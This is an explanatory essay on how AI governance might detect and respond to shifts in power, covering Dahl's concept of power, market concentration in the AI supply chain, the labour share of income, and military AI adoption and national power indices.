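# How governance frameworks should measure and respond to shifts in power caused by AI

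## What power is and how AI can shift it

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, agencies, treaties and company commitments that steer how people build and use AI. Most of it deals with the safety of particular systems, such as whether a hiring tool discriminates or a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions. A smaller part deals with power. AI can change what an employer can demand of its staff, what one state can demand of another, and what a government can do without its citizens' cooperation, even when every system works as its makers intended. Anyone who wants to respond to such changes must first detect them, which requires a workable idea of what power is.

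Scholars have not settled on a definition of power. According to the political scientist Daniel Drezner (2019), everyone in international relations agrees that power is the field's defining concept, but not on what it means. For measuring power, though, the best starting point is still an article from the 1950s.

### Dahl's account

The political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* (1957) that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not have done anyway. A police officer who diverts traffic has power over the drivers, but a bystander who tells them to keep to the right does not, because they were going to do that anyway. Power on this account is a relation, so describing a company as powerful is incomplete without specifying whom it has power over and in what matters.

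Dahl split the relation into parts. The *bases* of A's power are the resources A can draw on, such as money, a legal right or an army, and they are inert until A uses them. The *means* are the ways of using them, often a threat or a promise. The *scope* is the set of B's actions that A can affect. The amount of power, which later writers call its *degree*, is a difference between two probabilities:

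M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the probability that B does a certain thing if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B does it if A does nothing. Dahl imagined a student who had a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, but a 99% chance if Dahl threatened to fail him. Dahl's power over the student's holiday reading is then 0.98. If the threat made no difference, his power would be zero.

M can also fall below zero. Dahl's example is a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn. Dahl was willing to call this "negative power", but most people would not. The sociologist Max Weber, whom Who Rules America's *Studying Power* quotes alongside Dahl, had tied power to the chance of realising one's own will. The definition used from here on keeps that element, so power means an actor's ability to change what another actor does in the direction the first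 actor wants.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for scoring power among the organisations that shape AI, adds to Dahl's dimensions what A gives up to exert influence and what B gives up by complying or refusing.

In an invented example, a cloud company rents AI chips to a university and wants the university's AI lab to rewrite its software for a new chip the company has designed. The company's bases of power are its chips, the data centres that house them and enough cash to sell below cost for a while. If the company does nothing, the lab has perhaps a 10% chance of rewriting the software this year. The company's means are an offer of twelve months' free computing time on the new chip and a message that the academic discount on the old ones is under review. These raise the chance to 70%, so the degree of its power is 0.6. The scope is narrow,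 since the offer affects which chips the lab uses and perhaps which research topics it takes up, but not whom the university admits or how it marks exams.

Giving away computing time costs the company little when its chips are idle, but in a shortage it could have sold those hours to a paying customer. The lab would have to spend some months rewriting code if it complied, and if it refused, it would lose the discount or, if no other provider had spare capacity, the research programme.

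The company's power depends mostly on that last cost. If a public research facility with plenty of chips opened nearby, the company would still have all its processors, but the lab could refuse it without losing much, and the degree of the company's power might fall from 0.6 to almost zero. The university also has power over the company, because it trains engineers the company wants to hire and publishes evaluations that can embarrass it. That is a separate relation with its own bases, scope and costs.

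### Why counting resources is not enough

As the university case shows, two actors with the same stock of chips can have very different amounts of power. It is still tempting to measure power by counting chips, money and soldiers, because they are much easier to observe than changed probabilities. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of competition between nations, assumes that a country's power in AI follows from its total computing capacity in zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ arithmetic operations a second).

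Analysts of world politics met this problem long before AI. *Power Analysis and World Politics*, by the political scientist David Baldwin (1979), compares two explanations for why the United States failed in Vietnam despite having more military resources than any other country. The first is that the stronger side used its resources badly. The second, which Baldwin preferred, is that its resources were wrong for that conflict, as if it held "a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Nuclear weapons, for example, help a state deter a nuclear attack, but they don't help it win over villagers in a distant country, and they make it harder to get one of its citizens elected UN Secretary-General. *Power analysis* (Guzzini, 2010) adds a reason to distrust the first explanation, which is that it can be made to fit any outcome after the fact, so no evidence could count against it.

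There is also no common measure for different kinds of power. Dahl could get ten students to turn up for a Friday exam, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought the question of who had more power had no answer until someone decided, for a particular purpose, to treat the two cases as comparable. This matters for theories of the balance of power, which, as Guzzini points out, need a common measure. Realists, who explain world politics by states' pursuit of power, reply that diplomats have repeatedly found one. Guzzini answers that any such measure is a convention and lasts only while the parties accept it. That is true, but a convention may be enough for a treaty.

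Measuring power by outcomes instead of resources has its own problems. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. Harry Byrd ranked near the top on tax and economic policy and near the bottom on foreign policy, and Theodore Green roughly the reverse, so a single overall ranking would have misdescribed both. Worse, nobody had recorded what the senators did before each vote, so the researchers had to infer it from the vote itself. A senator who merely guessed the winning side and joined it would have scored as highly influential. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon, and it would apply equally to a company that regularly endorses bills that are about to pass.

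Some actors have far more influence than their computing hardware would suggest. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) examines "technological swing states", countries that gain leverage over international AI rules from their position between larger players. The paper acknowledges that its argument needs testing on more cases, but if it is even partly right, ranking countries by computing capacity would miss this leverage.

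Resource counts are still useful. Dahl considered the study of the bases of power indispensable because actors with different bases are very likely to get different responses. A chip count is best understood as an indicator, an observable sign of power, which nobody can observe directly. Its usefulness depends on the argument that connects it to someone's behaviour.

### Power without a visible contest

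Dahl's measure requires an act by A and a response by B. Critics pointed to cases where an observer would see neither.

One way to exercise power is to keep issues off the agenda. Suppose the university's budget committee never discusses buying its own chips, because everyone on it assumes that the cloud company would then stop donating. The company gets what it wants without making a threat, and the committee never takes a vote. The political scientists Bachrach and Baratz, who drew attention to such "nondecisions", called this the second face of power. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticized them for conflating covert control by a particular actor with a general bias in how institutions work, and argued that the concept did little for empirical research. This is a serious problem for anyone designing an indicator, because there is no end to the things a committee does not discuss. Comparing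 institutions is still workable. If most universities debate buying chips and the ones with a large corporate donor do not, that is some evidence that the donors' influence keeps the issue off the agenda.

The political theorist Steven Lukes went further and argued that an actor can shape what other people want, so that no conflict arises. This is directly relevant to AI because people increasingly get information and advice through it. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) lists economic, authoritative and physical power alongside two informational forms, epistemic power (control over data and over what passes for fact) and narrative power (control over how people interpret the facts). It describes AI's influence as most visible in these two forms.

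Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also propose treating some AI systems as actors in their own right, arguing that other actors must adapt to the systems' outputs and cannot easily avoid them. This seems premature for measurement. A bank whose fraud-detection system freezes a customer's account chose that system and can replace it, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues themselves describe the legitimacy of AI as borrowed from the institutions that deploy it. Kim and colleagues assign the power to the organisations behind the systems, which is more useful for measurement as long as somebody can switch the system off.

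The last addition is *structural power*, which Susan Strange, a British scholar of the world economy, described in 1988 as the power to shape the frameworks within which others have to operate (reprinted in Gwynn, *Trade as a Secondary Structure*). She traced it to control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Control over knowledge includes setting the terms on which others can access it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) applies the idea to AI, where the framework consists of finance, chip supply chains, cloud platforms and technical standards. A country can adopt AI widely without controlling any of these. In the campus example, once every computer science course teaches the cloud company's programming tools, the company's design decisions affect even labs that have never signed a contract with it.

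Structural power is hard to define precisely. Haggart and Germain (2025), who want to revive Strange's approach for the digital economy, report complaints in *Strangely inspired* that her benchmarks were imprecise and that she never properly explained how the four structures interact. Guzzini notes that structural power also includes unintended effects, which fits poorly with a definition of power that refers to what A wants. A reasonable compromise is to treat control over the terms other people face as a basis of power, and to ask separately whether the holder uses it.

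### Shifts, fluctuations and harms

AI can alter any of these dimensions. It gives some actors new bases of power and makes certain means easier to use, as when one supervisor with monitoring software can watch thousands of workers. Perhaps most importantly, if AI can do B's work, B's refusal to cooperate hurts A less. This applies to soldiers and officials as well as factory staff.

A *power shift* is a lasting change in who has power over whom. A chip shortage strengthens whoever has chips, but that advantage may vanish when new factories open, in which case it was not a power shift. A temporary change can become lasting through dependence. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how an organisation redesigns its procedures around an AI system's outputs, its staff learn to work with the system rather than around it, and it then buys other tools that rely on the system, until removing it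 would be highly disruptive. In principle, we can test whether a change is lasting by removing its original cause and seeing whether the old relation returns. Nobody can run that test in advance, so every claim that a shift will last is partly a forecast.

A shift in power is not necessarily harmful. A tenant who uses a chatbot to understand a lease gains some power against the landlord, and few people would want a regulator to reverse that. Kim and colleagues state that their index is not meant to eliminate disparities, since governments arguably ought to have more power than technology companies over regulations. Shifts that leave fewer actors with more power and weaker checks on them call for more suspicion. This is *power concentration*, and it is worrying partly because the people who lose power may no longer be able to correct a mistake.

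### Two families of response

Proposals for dealing with power shifts fall into two broad families. What follows describes them as pure types.

A *strategy-oriented framework* treats AI governance as a way to improve or stabilise one actor's position relative to its rivals. Its adherents compare their side's power with that of rivals, usually other states. They count it a success if their side keeps a lead, or if the balance is stable enough that no one gains by upsetting it. They prefer export controls, public investment in chips and power stations, alliances and deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states try to preserve their relative power because no authority stands above them and help from others is uncertain. US Vice President JD Vance took a similar line at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, when he said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future.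 The danger is that all sides reason this way. *AI Sovereignty*, although it places great weight on computing capacity, warns that arms races might follow once decision-makers fixate on their adversaries' relative AI power.

A *regulation-oriented framework* sets general legal rules for classes of actors or conduct and enforces them through agencies and courts. It is concerned with the power any actor has over the people who depend on it, including that of the government that writes the rules. It succeeds if those who hold power remain answerable, so that customers can leave, courts can overturn decisions, and voters can remove officials. Its preferred tools are competition law, duties to disclose and submit to audits, and legal limits on the state. Such rules apply only within their jurisdiction and tend to arrive late. They may also fail to address power at all. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues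 criticise the EU's AI Act, which bases its duties on how risky each use of AI is, for leaving the concentration of power further up the supply chain comparatively unexamined.

The two families need different measurements. Balancing rivals requires comparing their overall power, which Dahl and Baldwin thought could not be done in general. A regulator can often examine one relation at a time and ask whether a particular company's customers are able to leave.

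In practice, governments mix the two. The United States restricts other countries' access to advanced chips while it debates safety rules at home, and the EU pursues competitiveness programmes alongside the AI Act. According to Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues, China treats AI at once as a strategic industry, as infrastructure to secure and as a publisher of content to police. A single instrument can also mix the two. An export control is regulation in form, with licences and an agency to issue them, but it aims to hold back a rival. It therefore makes more sense to sort measures by their aim than by their legal form.

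Whatever the family, a complete response to a power shift has five parts: cause, indicator, trigger, response and evaluation. In the university's case, the cause might be that AI developers have bought most of the available chips, leaving labs with no alternative to their current provider. A possible indicator is the share of academic computing that comes from a single provider. The trigger is a condition that officials set in advance, such as the share exceeding 60% for two years in a row. The response could be a publicly funded computing centre, or a rule requiring providers to make it easy for customers to move their work elsewhere. Evaluation then has to check whether the relation between the provider and the labs has changed. If the provider's share falls to 40% but the labs still depend on it too much to turn down its offers, the response has changed the indicator without reducing the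 provider's power.

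## Economic power: market concentration and the share going to workers

The lab in the university example depended on its cloud company because no other supplier had chips to spare. Customers across the economy could be in the same position if a few firms own most of the means of producing AI. Workers could also lose economic power if employers can use software to do the same work. Either could happen without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

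### Why AI markets tend to concentrate

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) starts from the costs of a foundation model, a large AI model that a developer trains once on vast amounts of data and then adapts to many uses. The developer pays for the initial training before it sells anything. For Google's Gemini Ultra, the computing alone cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. Adapting a model to a particular use, such as health advice, costs much less, and answering one more question costs very little. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as the number of customers grows (economies of scale). The same model can also serve programmers, copyeditors and travel agents (economies of scope).

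High fixed costs also limit how many developers can survive. Suppose, for illustration, that customers pay a total of $100 billion a year more than it costs to run the AI models, and that each developer must spend $10 billion a year to stay competitive. At most ten developers can break even. If the cost of staying competitive triples in a year while the market doubles, only six can break even, and after another such year only four. A tripling is plausible. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on the computing power used to train leading AI systems had grown about threefold a year over 15 years. They don't conclude that a monopoly is inevitable, because the market is also growing quickly and nobody knows whether it or the costs will grow faster.

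Internet platforms are a partial precedent for AI. Many of them faced years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or a few firms took over the market. Economies of scale and users' reluctance to switch helped cause this, and both are present in AI. Network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people join it, are much weaker in AI, since a ChatGPT user gains little when a friend signs up. Conversations with users supply training data, but they are not the main source of improvement. If extra data bring rapidly diminishing returns, a developer with fewer users can catch up.

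AI also has a feedback loop that platforms lacked. A lab with a better internal model than its competitors can use it to write code and do research for the next model, and so finish that model sooner. Whether the lead widens depends on how quickly further progress gets harder. In the extreme case, a model that improves itself without human help could put its lab far ahead of every competitor.

The position of model developers also depends on who owns the chips, the cloud services and the software through which customers use AI. A firm that owns several of these can charge rival developers more for computing, reserve scarce chips for its own models, or build its model into programs that people already use. Google designs its own AI chips, trains its Gemini models and puts them into Gmail. Microsoft had provided close to $14 billion of funding to OpenAI by 2024 and was also its exclusive cloud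 provider, which gave Microsoft a great deal of leverage once it began developing competing models. Common ownership can also benefit customers, because an integrated firm doesn't have to add a profit margin at every stage. In the terms used earlier, common ownership is a basis of power whether or not the owner uses it against anyone.

### Measuring concentration

Competition agencies usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares, in percent, of all firms in a market:

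HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring gives extra weight to large firms. The index is 10,000 when one firm has the whole market and 100 when a hundred firms have equal shares. If four firms have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30 percent, and the index rises to 3,400. In general, a merger of firms with shares a and b raises the index by 2ab, which here is 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

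Under the Justice Department's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 US merger guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The merger in the example easily exceeds both index thresholds, so the presumption applies even though the merged firm's share is exactly 30%, not above it. The companies can try to rebut the presumption with other evidence.

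These levels still apply. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger review with the Justice Department, told staff in 2025 that the guidelines remain in effect, according to Axinn's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect*. But the Global Legal Post describes the current enforcers as "deal-friendly", so the same score may now lead to a different decision.

The agencies also have to find out about a deal. Companies generally have to file before a merger only if the deal is worth more than $133.9 million, according to Davis Polk's *2026 HSR Act jurisdictional thresholds* (2026). Some deals are hard to classify at any size. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid $650 million for a licence. Korinek and Vipra call such deals "acquisitions-by-proxy". Inflection still existed afterwards, so counting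 companies would have missed most of the change.

Partnerships cause a similar problem. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, had 30%. Together they contribute 2,421 points to the HHI if we count them as rivals and 4,761 if we count them as one firm. The market was highly concentrated either way, but their contribution nearly doubles if we interpret their contract as making them one firm.

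*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, raises the same difficulty with market boundaries. It also cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power, because efficient firms may be winning customers. The HHI is therefore best used to decide which markets to investigate. Determining whether a supplier has power over its customers requires finding out what they would lose by leaving.

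### The AI supply chain, layer by layer

The most recent broad survey of these markets is *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It has data up to April 2026 and identifies different risks in each layer of the supply chain, from chips to finished applications.

| Layer | What favours large or early firms | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
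| Chips | High fixed costs, long development times, software that ties customers to one maker | Dependence on a few suppliers, which may favour their largest customers |
| Cloud computing | Heavy investment, high switching costs | Cloud providers use their position to win neighbouring AI markets |
| Data | Exclusive partnerships, data from existing users | Rivals lose access to the best datasets |
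| Foundation models | Training costs, reputation, models that help to improve themselves | A few developers gain lasting leads and choose who may use their best models |
| Applications | Network effects, default settings, bundling with other products | One product takes over a use and customers cannot easily leave |

Evidence of competition is strongest for models. The number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. The OECD also tracks the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance a customer can buy at each price. Over three years, the number of developers on that frontier grew from two to eight, and a place on it typically lasted only a few months.

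The markets for cloud computing and for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, are both highly concentrated. In 2023 three companies had 74% of the global cloud market, and Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market. US agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), and Nvidia's share alone adds 8,100 points to the GPU market's score. Even if the three cloud companies were equal in size, they would add about 1,825 points to the cloud market's score, which is already above the level the agencies treat as highly concentrated.

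This contrast between contested models and concentrated inputs already existed in 2024. Korinek and Vipra found late that year that users preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one in only about 58% of comparisons, while one estimate from the same year put Nvidia's share of the data-centre GPU market at 98%. However, the brief compares model data from 2026 with chip and cloud shares from 2023, so it cannot show how concentrated the inputs are now. The OECD also cautions that whether the concentration harms competition depends on how the firms behave, which needs further analysis.

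Investment figures are more up to date. The brief puts capital spending by the five largest US technology firms at $400 billion in 2025 and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026, a rise of 65%. The forecast covers all capital spending, not only spending on AI.

Few newcomers can match such sums. The best counterexample is Elon Musk's xAI, which had one of the three top-ranked models within 17 months of its founding in 2023. Korinek and Vipra take this as a sign that the market is open to anyone willing to spend enough. Companies that can't spend that much have to rent computing power, often from companies that also sell competing models.

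### How income and bargaining power move from workers to owners

Workers could lose out even if competition among AI companies stays fierce. The *labour share* is the part of economic output that workers receive as pay and benefits. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. The labour share falls whenever output grows faster than total pay.

Whether AI lowers the labour share depends on how easily it replaces workers. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), a theoretical model, expresses this condition using the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is roughly the percentage by which firms increase their use of AI relative to labour when AI's relative price falls by 1%. If the price falls by 10% and firms use 20% more AI relative to labour (σ = 2), their spending on AI rises relative to wages, and the labour share falls. If they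 use only 5% more (σ = 0.5), their spending on AI falls relative to wages, and the labour share rises. At σ = 1, the labour share does not change.

The labour share can fall even when wages rise. In the model's baseline case, workers receive 53% of output. Adding 10% to the stock of AI capital raises output by about 1.4% and wages by about 0.35%. The labour share falls by about 1%, or half a percentage point, because output grows faster than wages. These figures are illustrative. The baseline implies that AI capital earns around 14% of output, which is almost certainly far more than it earns today.

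We also need to look at bargaining, because a smaller share of income does not by itself mean less power. Suppose ten translators at a publishing house threaten to quit unless they get a raise. If losing them would cost the publisher $300,000 in recruitment and delayed books, it has reason to accept any demand below that. If an AI service could cover for them at a total cost of $50,000, the publisher can refuse anything higher. The most the translators can extract has fallen by five-sixths. Layoff statistics would not show this change, because nobody has lost a job, and the publisher may not even have bought the service.

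AI can also strengthen workers. If it doubled what each translator could produce but a translator still had to check every page, a walkout would cost the publisher more. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, US Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) raised the possibility that lower- and middle-income workers would gain most from AI, but also that inequality would widen.

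Replacing workers with AI would have larger consequences if the AI market were concentrated. If many companies sell AI that can replace translators, competition forces them to pass most of the savings on to publishers and perhaps to readers. If only one company sells it, that company can keep much of the gain. Korinek and Vipra consider the extreme case of AI that can do any cognitive task and, with suitable hardware, any other work that people allow it to do. The market for foundation models would then be the entire economy, and whoever controlled it would have power well beyond economic matters.

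### What the labour data show so far

Workers in US nonfarm businesses received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is the lowest figure since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that, by a Commerce Department measure covering the whole economy, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of gross domestic income.

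AI is unlikely to explain most of the decline in workers' share of income, because most of it happened long before companies could buy generative AI. The share was 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). GDN Online lists weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs abroad as long-standing causes, and mentions AI only as a potential recent one. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, believes the recent productivity gains also predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

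A single quarter's figure for the workers' share also deserves little weight, because movements of a few tenths of a percentage point are no larger than the revisions to the data. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) used 54.1% for the first quarter of 2026, but Phillips had 53.7% by August. Crosby reported 52.8% for the second quarter. Revisions must since have raised that figure to at least 53.0%, because otherwise the third quarter would not be the record low.

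Pay has followed the pattern in the theoretical model, in which wages rise while the labour share falls. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.1% and hourly pay, adjusted for consumer prices, rose 1.0%. But other causes could produce the same pattern. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 54. A chip designer with very few staff then adds 2 units of output and pays 0.2 of them in wages. The labour share falls to 53.1%, even though every existing worker earns the same as before and has lost no bargaining power. Profits rose sharply in 2026 (Crosby cites increases of $74.4 billion in the first quarter and $400.9 billion in the second), but a total for all companies does not show why.

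If AI were already driving a national shift, we would expect employers to use it intensively. A Census Bureau survey of firms found that 18% used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighting by employment raises the figure to 32%, because larger firms were more likely to use AI. In a separate survey in November 2025, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* reports both surveys.

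These figures do not measure how much of the work AI was doing, but most firms were not using it at all at the start of 2026. The OECD also argues that large productivity gains probably require companies to build AI into their core processes, which may happen slowly. AI is therefore unlikely to have had a large effect on national pay by early 2026.

The clearest warning concerns people at the start of their careers. Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Barr, of the Federal Reserve, saw signs that AI may be replacing labour in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. But he also said that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, and pointed to evidence that AI was increasing demand and adding jobs.

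Labour's share of income has been falling for long enough to suggest a real shift in power from workers to owners, but the evidence does not yet show that AI has caused such a shift nationally. Comparing similar occupations that differ in how much of their work AI can do would provide better evidence. AI would be a much more convincing explanation if pay rises shrank and job offers became scarcer mainly in the occupations where AI can do more of the work, and if this persisted through a period of strong demand for labour.

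### Do cheap and open models disperse economic power?

Many people expect AI to spread economic power more widely, and they have some good evidence. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, also lower the cost of entering the market, put pressure on established firms' prices and make customers less dependent on any one provider. Barr described a future in which competition makes AI "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity" and small businesses gain access to skills they could not previously afford.

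This dispersal is real for businesses that buy access to models, because a company that can switch to an equally good model next week has little to fear from its current supplier. But prices per token, the small unit of text by which developers usually charge, can be misleading. AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, use far more tokens than a chatbot. If the price per token falls to a fifth while a task takes ten times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

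When AI developers undercut each other, customers pay less for models but still have to buy or rent chips to run them, and cheap models may even increase demand for chips. A company that gives its model away may still be powerful. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta could release its Llama models for free in part because it earned its money from advertising.

Developers can also restrict access to their best models. The OECD cites Anthropic, which released its Mythos models only to selected companies for cybersecurity reasons, and warns that such arrangements can give large established firms an undue advantage.

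Concentration in chips may not last. High profits attract competitors, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all been working on their own AI chips. If they succeed, Nvidia's share and the HHI for chips will fall. But these challengers are also leading cloud providers, and they develop or fund leading models. The chip market could become less concentrated while the same few companies gain control over more of the supply chain, and an index calculated separately for each market would show only the fall in chip concentration. On present evidence, falling prices and open models have weakened individual model developers' power over their customers, but there is little sign that they have weakened the power of those who own chips and data centres.

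Cheap AI can put employees at a disadvantage even in a perfectly competitive market. In the theoretical model described above, the labour share declines in the same scenario in which the rental price of AI capital falls by 4.7%. The publisher can refuse its translators' demands because the AI service is inexpensive, and with an open-weight model, refusing would cost it even less. The translators would benefit from low prices mainly if they could set up their own agency, use the same tools and keep the profits.

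## Military power and the danger of fast shifts between states

States bargain much as the publisher and its translators do, except that their alternative to a deal may be war. A state that would probably win a war can demand more without fighting, so AI can shift power between states simply by changing what their armed forces could do.

### What AI can do for an armed force

The most detailed public evidence of what a large military wants from AI comes from China. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024.

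Many of the requests concern intelligence. Satellites, radars and microphones collect far more data than analysts can review. Software can pick out the few images that show a ship, or match a faint sonar signal with a satellite photograph. The PLA repeatedly asked for ways to detect American vessels on and under the sea. Finding submarines would matter a great deal, because a nuclear power relies on keeping them hidden so it can retaliate after a surprise attack.

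AI also speeds up planning. According to Vision of Humanity, which summarises the Global Peace Index 2026, AI has cut the time needed to review and authorise a strike from about a day to about 20 seconds in several recent conflicts. This speed can allow a force to hit a missile launcher before it moves, but it leaves people little time to check that the target is correct. The PLA also sees decision-support software as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers.

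Autonomous weapons reduce the number of people a force needs. If every drone requires a pilot, the number of pilots limits the size of an attack. In one request, the PLA sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. A drone that can navigate and find its target on its own also keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2026) argues that cheap drones and AI are reducing the United States' military advantage over its adversaries, including non-state armed groups, and that the conflict with Iran was the first sign of this.

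In cyber operations, AI can search software for flaws that would take skilled people weeks to find. This helps attackers break in and defenders write patches, so the net effect depends largely on how quickly defenders install them. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for both offence and defence.

Logistics gets less attention, but the Pentagon hopes AI will help with it, according to C4ISRNet's *AI & ML Archives*. Suppose an air force has 100 aircraft, but only 60 can fly on a given day because the rest are waiting for parts. If software that predicts which parts will fail raises that number to 75, the air force gains a quarter more usable aircraft without buying any.

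### Owning the technology and fielding it

A country can lead the world in AI research and still have an army that barely uses AI. The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much each unit costs and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. Few navies mastered aircraft carriers because they required money for the ships, trained deck crews, and admirals willing to build a fleet around aircraft instead of battleships. The demands of military AI vary more. A small drone is cheap and a platoon can learn to fly it, but a network that passes targets from any sensor to any gun requires rival services to share data and give up some control.

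Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). General-purpose technologies such as electricity strengthen an economy when many industries adopt them, which takes decades and a large supply of ordinary engineers. The country that made the breakthrough may therefore not gain the most. If AI follows this pattern, counting leading models will overstate the power of a country whose factories and military units cannot use them.

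Recent work on military AI mostly supports this distinction. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) attributes the American gap in adapting to military AI to institutions rather than technology, and argues that scarcity has pushed adversaries towards more lethal choices than well-funded Western procurement allows. *Europeanising NATO* (ICDS, 2026) finds that adoption is uneven among European NATO members, and that the United States dominates both the military use of AI and the industry behind it.

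China has tried to close its own gap by buying from outside its traditional defence industry, whose large state-owned groups have struggled with AI. Georgetown University's CSET examined 2,857 AI-related PLA contracts awarded to 1,560 organisations in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were firms with no declared state ownership. The top contract winners were still mostly state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties.

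Militaries also become dependent on their suppliers when they field AI they do not own. *The AI Balance of Power*, by Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that US private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. As a result, the American military relies on models that private companies control. It used Anthropic's Claude in operations in Iran even while the Pentagon was in dispute with the company. Smaller states also depend on foreign suppliers. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, published by Tech Policy Press, points out that even a military system built at home needs foreign chips, models and cloud services.

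### Measuring national power, before and after AI

The most widely used measure of national power is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which comes with Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, a data set covering 1816 to 2022. For each year, it takes a state's share of the world total of military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. The score is the average of the six shares:

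CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

The formula does not include chips, software or skill. A new data centre raises a country's score through the electricity it uses, but a steelworks may raise it more, because both its energy use and its steel output count. If a state with 12% of the world's soldiers replaced half of them with drones, its score would drop by about one percentage point, even if its army had become stronger. The index is also sensitive to errors. In an early release, a typing mistake in the number of Russian military personnel for 2000 gave Russia a score of 0.11 instead of 0.05.

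In *The Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley objects to gross indicators such as population and GDP because they count a country's assets without its liabilities. A large population produces a lot, but the country also has to feed, police and defend it. Beckley proposes measuring net resources, meaning assets minus liabilities, and uses GDP multiplied by GDP per person as a rough proxy. If two countries each produce $10 trillion a year, one with a billion people and the other with 250 million, the less populous country scores four times as high.

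The proxy would capture some of AI's effects, since a country that becomes more productive scores higher. But the score rises only after the gains appear in the national accounts, and a rival may have fielded a new weapon by then. The score also does not reflect dependence, so a country that rents all its AI from abroad can have the same score as the country it rents from. And if AI makes policing a large population much cheaper, one of Beckley's liabilities shrinks, but the proxy would not show this unless output changed too.

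*AI Sovereignty* proposes a replacement modelled on how analysts measure air power, which is by counting the generations of fighter aircraft a country can design and build. Its four measures are total computing capacity for AI agents, the ability to keep up with the newest generation of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), the range of models across the last three generations, and the total number of frontier models a country has produced. The analogy is imperfect because a fighter is already a weapon when it leaves the factory, whereas an army has to work out how to use a frontier model before benefiting from it. A country could therefore rank first on all four measures and still have no military applications for its models.

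Other recent attempts measure activity. The *Global Military AI Tracker* (2026) lists 73 countries, not including the United States and China, and finds documented military AI activity in all of them and a relevant strategy or policy in 54. The first figure is less striking because documented activity is one of the grounds for listing a country. The tracker also counts national AI strategies that merely have security implications. It is useful for finding out who supplies whom, but the presence of documented activity can't be used to rank the listed countries, since they all have it.

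Counts of procurement documents depend heavily on the definition of AI. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) found 1,617 relevant tenders since 2020 by searching for Chinese words meaning "smart" and "intelligence". Probasco and colleagues found more than five times as many requests in only two years. They searched with keywords and a language model, and their definition of AI included virtual reality and data management. They left out classified documents and found no requests for major weapons systems. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments more than finished capabilities.

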